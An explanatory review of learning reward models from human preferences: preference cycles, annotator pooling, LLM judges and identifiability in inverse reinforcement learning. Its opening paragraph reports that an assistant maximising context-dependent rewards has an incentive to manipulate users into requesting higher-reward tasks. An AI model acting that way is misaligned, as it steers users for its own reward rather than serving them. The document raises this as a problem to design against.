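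Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant given a different reward in each context, and built to maximise the total, has an incentive to influence which contexts it is in. If translation can earn 10 points and bookkeeping only 4, the assistant does better by persuading its user to ask for translations. They propose that the assistant should have complete preferences within any fixed schedule of contexts but treat outcomes under different schedules as incomparable, so that it has no stable reason to prefer one schedule to another. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

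More generally, they propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, recognises when a choice is hard, helps the user understand it and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It also respects other people and may refuse a request to harm them.

They argue that current training already works partly this way. Developers often ask annotators which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, rather than which one they would enjoy, so the resulting comparisons are evidence about a standard. The choice of question can change what a developer should do with the same votes. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. That majority settles what people would enjoy, but if the question is what the model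 ought to do, there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto.

A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to judgments of helpfulness and get a score for every answer. The score estimates how well an answer meets a standard, and it is affected by any disagreement about what the standard requires. If two annotators rank a blunt answer and a tactful one differently because they disagree about what a good assistant should do, averaging their votes gives a number without settling the disagreement.

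## Do human judgments fit a single score?

Even if two annotators each have a consistent ranking, averaging their votes can produce a score that fits neither of them. One person's judgments and the pooled judgments of many people therefore need separate tests.

The answer also depends on what counts as fitting. The Bradley–Terry model requires the scores to give the exact odds for every pair. A much weaker requirement is that the option that usually wins a comparison has the higher score. Judgments that form a Condorcet cycle fail even this weaker requirement, which is why most experiments look for cycles.

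### One person choosing repeatedly

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce reliable preference cycles in the laboratory, starting from a rule that seems reasonable. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so when two candidates differ by 3 IQ points or less, she picks the more experienced one. X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their experience, but Z to X because Z's IQ is 6 points higher. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, even though she made no mistakes.

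Tversky designed five gambles to encourage people to use such a rule. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. With each later gamble, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, up to gamble e, which offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring chances looked much the same. He expected people to pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance of winning when comparing gambles far apart in the series.

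Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, the requirement that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The violation was statistically significant for five of them. One participant described using almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. Yet when Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

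Five out of 18 is a high rate, but Tversky had designed the gambles to produce cycles and said he was not testing whether preferences are transitive in general. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

### Several rankings in one head

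*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) disputes that such data show cyclic preferences. It imagines a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place nearer to the room where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices from different days.

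Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use the triangle condition to test whether a mixture of rankings could have produced a person's choices. With three options, this test is harder to pass than weak stochastic transitivity, because it allows two thirds of all possible sets of probabilities rather than three quarters. They reanalysed data from Tversky and from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that violations occur about 5 per cent of the time, which is the rate of false positives their test would produce if nobody had cyclic preferences.

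The choices of Tversky's first participant look cyclic but may still satisfy the condition that P(a over c) + P(c over e) − P(a over e) cannot exceed 1. The observed sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, but with 20 answers per pair its standard error is about 0.17, so chance could easily explain the excess. For two of the other participants, the largest excess is 0.35, or about two and a half standard errors. They are the best candidates for real cycles, although there are 20 such sums to check for each person, and some will look large by chance.

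Mistakes can also produce cycles. Suppose someone firmly ranks A above B above C but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. If they compare each pair once, their answers form a cycle if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A person with an error rate of 10 per cent therefore produces cycles 9 per cent of the time, and one who answers at random does so 25 per cent of the time. A count of cycles means little unless we also know the error rate.

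Even with an error rate, the number of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two people who rank objects numbered 0 to 101 from highest to lowest, each with one pair reversed. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100.

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) points out another assumption, that a person draws a new ranking for each choice. The adviser instead keeps the same ranking all day. If the student asked all three questions every day, her answers within a day would never be cyclic. Someone who drew again from the same three rankings for each question would have the same totals but give cyclic answers on a third of days. Grouping answers by day can therefore reveal stable moods that don't show up in the totals.

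Suppose a third person really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time. Their answers would follow exactly the same probabilities as those of the person who draws a fresh ranking for each question, so we couldn't tell the two apart from their choices alone, however many times we asked.

### Later experiments on individuals

Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have led to different conclusions, partly because researchers use different standards. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several later studies did not find Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and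 transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and report that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. The adviser also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so their finding is compatible with that of Regenwetter and colleagues. However, a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time predicts where the violations occur, which is evidence for real cycles.

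Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found stronger evidence with lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average. If the draws are independent, A has a five in nine chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and so does C of paying more than A. Someone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. With lotteries designed along these lines, they found that such a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

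Pásztor and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Alós-Ferrer and others as evidence of cycles in human preference data. Together, the experiments suggest that some people have cyclic preferences, but the clearest cases come from options that researchers designed to produce them. A mixture of rankings usually fits ordinary choices.

Scores can describe the adviser's preferences only if they are assigned to each combination of meeting place and day, rather than to each place alone. A machine that records the day can learn her preferences with an ordinary reward function. If the day isn't recorded, her preferences will appear to form a cycle, and the machine may treat her as irrational or careless.

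### Three people, one cycle

Pooling judgments from several people has the same effect. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, although nobody's own preferences are cyclic.

Groups of unequal size can also produce a cycle. If people with Ana's ranking make up 45 per cent of annotators, Ben's 35 per cent and Cleo's 20 per cent, then A beats B with 65 per cent, B beats C with 80 per cent and C beats A with 55 per cent. With only these three rankings, the majorities form a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the annotators.

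Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how common such cycles are. They use the weak standard, under which a reward model captures a preference if it gives the higher reward to the majority's choice in each pair. They prove that, without ties, such a model exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also simulated preferences over three answers by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle.

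With more answers, a cycle becomes nearly certain. For n answers and at least three annotators, they prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers and draws it independently of the others. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, each answer has a weight, and an annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks the next in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of answers grows.

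A simple case shows why the probability rises so fast. With three annotators, three answers and equally likely rankings, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty answers can be divided into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent one in 18 chance of a cycle. The probability that at least one of these groups contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44 per cent. For 300 answers it is over 99 per cent, even without counting the other possible groups of three.

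Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. The theorem supports this for the majority votes of a fixed panel, but it is weak evidence about the population the panel is drawn from. In their weighted model, the probability that a random annotator ranks answer A above answer B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A single score therefore fits the population perfectly, and the cycles arise because a small panel is an imperfect sample of it. If all rankings are equally likely, the population splits evenly on every pair, which fits a model that gives every answer the same score. Real populations may well contain cycles, but this theorem does not show that they do.

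A cycle also need not affect the choice of the best answer. In an example from the same paper, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the votes. The probability that one answer beats all the others falls slowly as answers are added. With three annotators, it halves each time the number of answers quadruples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Why the machine serves lukewarm coffee

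Pooling different people's choices can cause serious errors even without a cycle. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people choosing between coffees at two random temperatures, with 40 per cent of the comparisons coming from a person who loved iced coffee and 60 per cent from one who loved hot coffee. A model trained on the pooled choices served lukewarm coffee.

A simpler version with five coffees shows how this can happen. Suppose both people always choose according to their rankings, and every pair of coffees comes up equally often.

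| Coffee | Rank for the iced-coffee lover (40%) | Rank for the hot-coffee lover (60%) | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-frozen | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| Iced | 1 | 4 | 55% |
| Lukewarm | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Hot | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| Scalding | 5 | 3 | 30% |

The majority always agrees with the hot-coffee lover's ranking, so there is no cycle, and Liu and colleagues' weak standard is easy to meet. But Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their average win rates. It puts lukewarm coffee first because that beats the half-frozen and scalding coffees every time, though nobody would choose it if all five coffees were available.

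The comparisons do show signs that they come from people with different tastes. One person who liked both iced and hot coffee would reject lukewarm coffee almost every time it appeared beside either. In the pooled data, lukewarm coffee loses to iced coffee only 40 per cent of the time and to hot coffee only 60 per cent. Dumoulin and colleagues used such differences to separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice. The same approach failed on annotators who preferred short or long sentences, and they describe the general problem as open.

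### What the representation hides

These examples give every option its own score, whereas a chatbot's reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from that list. Two answers with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out how this affects the misfit.

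They measure a reward model by its excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts people's choices than a model that knows the true pooled probability for every pair. They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, possibly with different scores from the others, and prove that the excess loss is exactly the sum of two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ F(r(y) − r(y′))).

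KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is the pooled probability that people prefer answer y to y′, and F is the Bradley–Terry curve. p̃ is the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from (y, y′). The first part, the embedding loss, measures the information the embedding discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the information that remains.

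Their example is the two-thirds cycle. Suppose two yes-or-no features describe three answers. A has only the first feature, B only the second, and C both. An embedding that records only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. People prefer A to B two thirds of the time and C to B one third of the time, which averages to one half for this embedding. Equal scores fit that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. All the excess loss, about 0.057 for each comparison of two different answers, is embedding loss.

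An embedding with both features can distinguish all three answers, so the embedding loss falls to zero. But it also exposes the cycle, which no score can fit. The best scores are still equal, so the model still predicts 50 per cent for every pair. The excess loss is still 0.057, but the agreement cost has risen to account for all of it.

Dong and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the sum of the log-odds around each group of three answers. This sum is zero whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits. They also prove that as the embedding becomes finer, the embedding loss never rises and a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls. They infer that a representation of intermediate size can be better than both the smallest and the largest.

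Their theory assumes that a larger embedding keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes. Any score computable from the smaller embedding is then also computable from the larger one, so the lowest possible excess loss cannot rise. In the example it stays the same. If a larger embedding does worse in practice, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect training or a restriction on which scores are allowed.

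The researchers tested the split on three datasets of human judgments, with embeddings from pretrained language models. The datasets were Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers). In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The pattern was similar for DPO.

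The Jester and Sushi results help identify the source of the misfit. A person who rates jokes with numbers or ranks sushi cannot produce a cycle, because numbers and ranks are transitive, so any cycle in the pooled data must come from combining people. But the agreement cost can be positive even without cycles, as in the coffee example, where the majority's preferences are transitive but the odds do not fit the Bradley–Terry curve.

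### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, and these judges produce cycles too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models as judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. For each instruction in a standard test set, a judge compared three chatbots' answers in pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

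GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, with the highest rate when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons for over 96 per cent of instructions, so most of its cycles are probably weak evidence about its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where order did not affect any verdict, which suggests that position bias is not the only cause.

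Error could still account for many of the cycles. By the formula e(1 − e), a judge with a firm ranking would produce GPT-4-Turbo's rate by getting only about 4 to 9 per cent of its comparisons wrong. But two of the simplest remedies, asking the judge to reason step by step and allowing it to declare a tie, increased the number of cycles, although step-by-step reasoning reduced the judge's bias towards a position.

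When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among any three of the 20 chatbots. There were still small departures from the Bradley–Terry model. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. The model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would do the same, but it won 72 per cent of the time. A single score can thus summarise a chatbot's overall performance well but fail for its answers to particular questions, which are what a reward model has to score.

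*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that one language model, asked the same questions many times, can answer like a group of people with different preferences. The model may follow one consistent ordering in some conversations and another in others, so that the pooled answers form a cycle, as the adviser's did. A mixture model can recover the separate orderings. The pooled answers can also look stable when individual conversations differ in ways that matter to users.

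### How much is noise, pooling or real intransitivity

How much of the misfit comes from noise, pooling or real intransitivity depends on whose judgments researchers collect and how they collect them, so these studies do not support a single overall breakdown. In Jester and Sushi, none of the cycles come from individual intransitivity, by design. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, noise and position bias could account for nearly all the cycles. For individual people, the reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues found no more violations of transitivity than chance would produce, but Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries produced many real cycles.

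Researchers can measure the misfit without knowing its cause. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a method that splits comparison data into a part consistent with one ranking, a part made up of local cycles, and a part that conflicts only around longer loops. The method would give the same result for Ana, Ben and Cleo as for one annotator who had a cyclic preference and made mistakes a third of the time. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a record of who made each choice, and they need the same person to compare all three pairs. Repeating the questions within a session would show how often people contradict themselves, and repeating them on another day would show whether their rankings change.

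Developers often treat cycles as faults to remove. *ELSPR* (2025) removes non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that combines people and language models and looks for cycles and near ties. If a raw annotation creates a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the process corrects the annotation or gives it less weight. The resulting labels had an agreement rate of 93 per cent on objective questions and 84 per cent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 per cent for human annotation alone.

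These figures suggest that the process removes a lot of noise. But if a cycle comes from three groups with different tastes, correcting one of its comparisons means overruling whichever majority preference contradicts the reward model. The cleaned dataset will then fit a single score better than people's original judgments did, so its good fit is not evidence that the original judgments fitted a single score.

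## How far choices determine the numbers

Even when a reward function fits someone's choices perfectly, part of it may come from the model's assumptions rather than from the person. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Usually many reward functions would still fit, and only what they have in common can be attributed to the person.

### What comparisons leave open

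The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scores only up to an added constant, and only up to a scale if β is unknown. With chatbots, annotators compare answers to the same question, so each question can have its own constant. Scores for answers to different questions are therefore not comparable. If a reward model gives 5 to a recipe and 2 to a poem, it does not follow from the comparisons that the recipe is better. Direct preference optimisation makes use of the per-question constant, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Its formula for the reward contains a sum over every possible answer to the question, which is impractical to compute, but the sum is the same for both answers and cancels.

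The choices of someone who never makes a mistake reveal only which option is better. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a program that learns from such choices. The reward functions that still fit the choices may put the difference between two outcomes anywhere from 1 to 10,000. The program treats that pair as uninformative because these functions all rank the two outcomes in the same order. This makes sense if a machine only has to rank outcomes, but the size of the difference matters if it has to decide whether to risk one outcome for another.

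### What demonstrations leave open

Tasks with many steps leave more open. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function have no effect on how it ranks policies. One is potential shaping, which gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds the change in this number to the reward for each step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

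Here the action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. The delivery van loses 1 for every move and gains 50 at its destination, with γ = 1. If Φ is minus the number of moves still needed, a move towards the destination now scores 0 and a move away scores −2. From four moves away, the total rises from 46 to 50 for the direct route and from 44 to 48 for a route with one wrong move. Every complete route from there gains 4, so the ranking is unchanged. If Φ(s) is instead the best total still available from s, shaping turns the rewards into advantages, which is why a van that follows exact advantages still drives well.

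Another harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability can give 5 either way instead. This change can also assign any reward to results that never happen. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes no difference either. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

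How a person chooses determines how much their behaviour reveals about their ranking of policies. If they take only the best actions, and take all of them at least sometimes, we learn which policies are best but not how the others compare. For example, someone who never steps on the rug may consider doing so a slight fault or a disaster. If they follow the Boltzmann model, they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so their behaviour reveals the whole ranking. Behaviour also reveals the whole ranking under the maximum causal entropy model, in which a person gives up some reward to keep their behaviour varied. Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons between clips can also identify the best policies if people judge by regret.

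### Consistency read as strength

These models measure how strongly someone prefers an option by how consistently they choose it. Suppose a person offered $1.01 or $1.00 takes the larger sum 999 times in 1,000, so the log-odds are ln 999, or about 6.9. The same person, asked repeatedly which of two careers they would rather have, picks one of them 60 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are ln 1.5, or about 0.4. With β = 1 for both choices, the difference in reward is 17 times as large for the extra cent as for the careers.

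The gap is larger for the cent because it is easier to see which sum is larger than to compare two careers, not because the cent matters more. One more slip in the thousand would reduce that gap from 6.9 to 6.2, a change greater than the whole gap between the careers. And if the slips come from pressing the wrong button, the person would make just as many when choosing between $1,000 and $1, so that gap would also be 6.9.

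We could read the gap as importance if every choice contained the same amount of noise, measured in units of reward. The Boltzmann model assumes this when it uses one β for everything. Suppose instead that one unit of reward is worth a dollar and that the better career is worth $100,000 more to this person. A β of about 690 for the sums of money and about 0.000004 for the careers reproduces their choices exactly. We cannot tell from the frequencies which description is right. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to preference data but does not assume that the scale measures annotators' noise, since disagreement can also come from an unclear task or from legitimate differences in taste.

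A better measure of importance is what the person would give up. If the split between the careers becomes even when the less popular one pays $5,000 a year more, the difference between them is worth about $5,000 a year, compared with one cent for the sums of money. This comparison works even if one choice is noisier than the other, as long as noise favours neither side when the options are equally good. It fails if the person is torn like Sartre's student, because their split might stay near 60/40 over a wide range of salaries, and then there is no definite sum to find.

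### Gambles and response times

Gambles provide another way to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. An analyst can look for the chance of winning €100 that a person finds as good as a certain €60. This measures strength by the risk the person accepts and doesn't depend on how consistently they choose. The result includes their attitude to risk, which is useful if the machine will face risks on their behalf, but a disadvantage if we want to know only how much they value the money.

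Risky choices may add little in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a Boltzmann-type model to choices in which the chooser's beliefs and utilities are both unknown. Adding risky choices made the utilities identifiable in principle, but at the planned sample size it narrowed the range of uncertainty around them by less than 1 per cent.

Response times are easier to collect. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the scores so that faster choices have larger gaps between the two options' scores. It can do this separately for each annotator, so that it doesn't treat a slow reader as someone with weak preferences. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons as the Bradley–Terry model to do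 equally well. But the simulated response times came from models in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices, so the result doesn't show that this holds for real annotators.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology that explains what the extra data can contribute. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations, and on average it moves towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold a. This gives two equations:

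P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a · Δ)) and average time = a · tanh(a · Δ) / Δ.

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2a in place of β, so choices alone determine only the product of the threshold a (caution) and the reward difference Δ (preference). Suppose two people each choose A 75 per cent of the time, but one has a threshold of 1 and a reward difference of 0.55, while the other has a threshold of 2 and a difference of 0.27. The second person takes four times as long on average, so the two equations together give a and Δ separately.

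This does not solve the problem of the cent and the careers. Suppose the person takes one second to choose between the sums of money and an hour to choose between the careers. Solving the equations gives a difference of about 1.9 for the cent and 0.003 for the careers, so the cent now appears about 550 times as important instead of 17 times. An hour is too long for a model of quick decisions to describe well, but the direction of the error is clear. Both speed and consistency measure how easily a person can tell which option is better. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly about response times. If anything in the model reflects importance, it is probably the threshold, which is how much evidence the person wants before deciding. In the example, the threshold is about 1.9 for the cent and 60 for the careers.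 Sawarni and colleagues treat it as known in their main analysis.

### Wanting the opposite

So far we have assumed that people's choices serve their wants, with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without that assumption. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a "planner". An observer sees only the behaviour, and any combination of planner and reward function that produces it could explain it. Suppose an owner always walks around the rug.

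| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| A clean rug | Takes the best action |
| A dirty rug | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Walks around the rug regardless |
| To make exactly the movements they make | Takes the best action |

All four explanations predict the owner's behaviour perfectly, so seeing another trip around the rug doesn't change their relative probabilities. A robot that acted on the second explanation would bring in mud. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Observing the owner in more situations doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the owner would do in every situation.

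Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third and fourth explanations need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second is the first with two minus signs added, one in the reward function and one in the planner, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

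Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds about it. It is plausible, but their argument is troubling enough without it, because the reversed explanation is as simple as the true one.

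### What would rule it out

People can work out what others want, so they must be relying on assumptions as well as on behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. An obvious one is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the owner who wants a dirty rug, but not the one who wants nothing and so cannot fail, or the one who wants to make certain movements and always succeeds. To exclude them, we could also assume that people want something and care about results such as the state of the rug.

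*Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), describes a program that uses a modest assumption to work out which of four coloured balloons a triangle is heading for in a grid world. The assumption is that the triangle takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining directions. All values of ε from 0 to 1 start out equally likely, so the hypotheses include a triangle that nearly always goes the wrong way.

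Suppose that for each balloon exactly one of the four directions is best at every step, and that the triangle takes ten steps that are all best for the red balloon and never best for the blue one. These steps are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable if the triangle wants the red balloon as if it wants the blue one, because the program assumes that a triangle that wanted the blue one would spread its mistakes evenly over the other three directions. If the triangle could move only left or right, there would be only one wrong direction, and the formula would make both goals equally probable however long it kept going left.

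Another proposal relies on resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time and attention. This is a reason to reject the idea that the owner always takes the worst action, since finding that action takes as much thought as finding the best one and achieves nothing. But it favours the idea that the owner only wants to make certain movements, because such an owner hardly needs to plan. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the theory is extremely difficult to apply in practice. Many biases can be explained as efficient in the environment where people evolved, but only by assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

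Researchers can also try to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The starting point is again a normative assumption. A reversed planner with a reversed reward would fit equally well, and the method avoids that pair only because it starts closer to the unreversed one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2019 Shah and others tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and others, in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

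Watching people pursue known goals works better, as it did for Reddy and colleagues with Lunar Lander. This method assumes that players asked to land the spacecraft are trying to land it. This assumption is hard to doubt, and it lets a program learn a great deal about the players' mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to reveal what people want. Their argument is weaker against researchers who are willing to assume that people mostly try to get what they want. But the right assumption is much less obvious in cases such as the smoker who wants to quit, where lighting a cigarette may or may not be a mistake. Preference functions have the same difficulty. They can predict the smoker's choice without a reward, but using those predictions to decide what a machine should offer means assuming that the choice is good for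 the smoker.

### Which errors the reward survives

Any model of how people choose will be wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) analyse a learner that assumes the wrong rule for how a person's reward function determines their behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The error is harmless if this reward function always has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, always ranks all policies the same way.

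| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any in which the best actions remain the most common | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard because it treats the most common action as the best one, but it fails when the best action is not the most common. Suppose one path leads left and three lead right, and the left path is better than each of the others by 0.5. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person goes left 62 per cent of the time. Under the maximum causal entropy model with a weight of 1, having three paths adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the value of going right, so the person goes left only 35 per cent of the time. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann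 model would conclude that the person prefers the right.

A wrong β is harmless under the theorem because the learner can consider rewards of any size. The household robot had only two hypotheses, with fixed reward differences of 1.1 and 0, so assuming β = 3 made it almost certain that its owner didn't care about the rug. If it had been able to consider other reward differences, it could have explained the same choices with a difference of about 0.37.

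A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer rewards that lead it to make wrong choices. Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 today or one of 8 tomorrow, and their discount factor is 0.9. Tomorrow's reward is worth 7.2 to them now, so they usually take the 10. If a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.5 and takes today's reward to be 10, it must set tomorrow's reward at 14.4 to get the same 7.2. It will choose as the person does as long as it plans with the same wrong factor in the same situation. But if both rewards are available today, the person wants the 10 and the learner chooses the other one. The learner also makes the wrong choice in the original situation if someone corrects its discount factor to 0.9, because it then values tomorrow's reward at 0.9 × 14.4, or about 13.

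An observer can never tell from behaviour which potential shaping has been applied to the reward. Shaping is harmless only if its formula uses the same discount factor as the one used to evaluate policies. With a different factor, the added terms no longer cancel along a route and can change which policy is best. This is a practical problem because, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note, most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant discount factor, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more slowly later.

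A wrong model of what actions lead to (the dynamics) causes a similar failure. Suppose someone takes a shortcut worth 1 although it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a vase. If they choose well, the vase is worth less than 100 to them. A learner that thinks the chance is 50 per cent will conclude that the vase is worth less than 2, and may later break it to save a little time. Behaviour is evidence only of an action's average reward, so the learner needs the right probabilities to work out the reward for each result.

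These theorems require exactly the same best policies or exactly the same ranking, but Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the environment will usually give similar policies. Restricting the possible reward functions can also help. If only one kind of event has any reward, for example, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. However, even a correct model of behaviour cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will still give the right policies after the environment's dynamics change, because the person's behaviour may never have depended on the rewards that now matter.

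### Hidden types of annotator

When the data come from many people, it may also be impossible to tell what preferences they hold. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider annotators who each compare one pair of answers. Suppose half of them have one reward function and the other half have its opposite. The votes on any pair then split evenly, just as they would if nobody had any preference, however many annotators take part.

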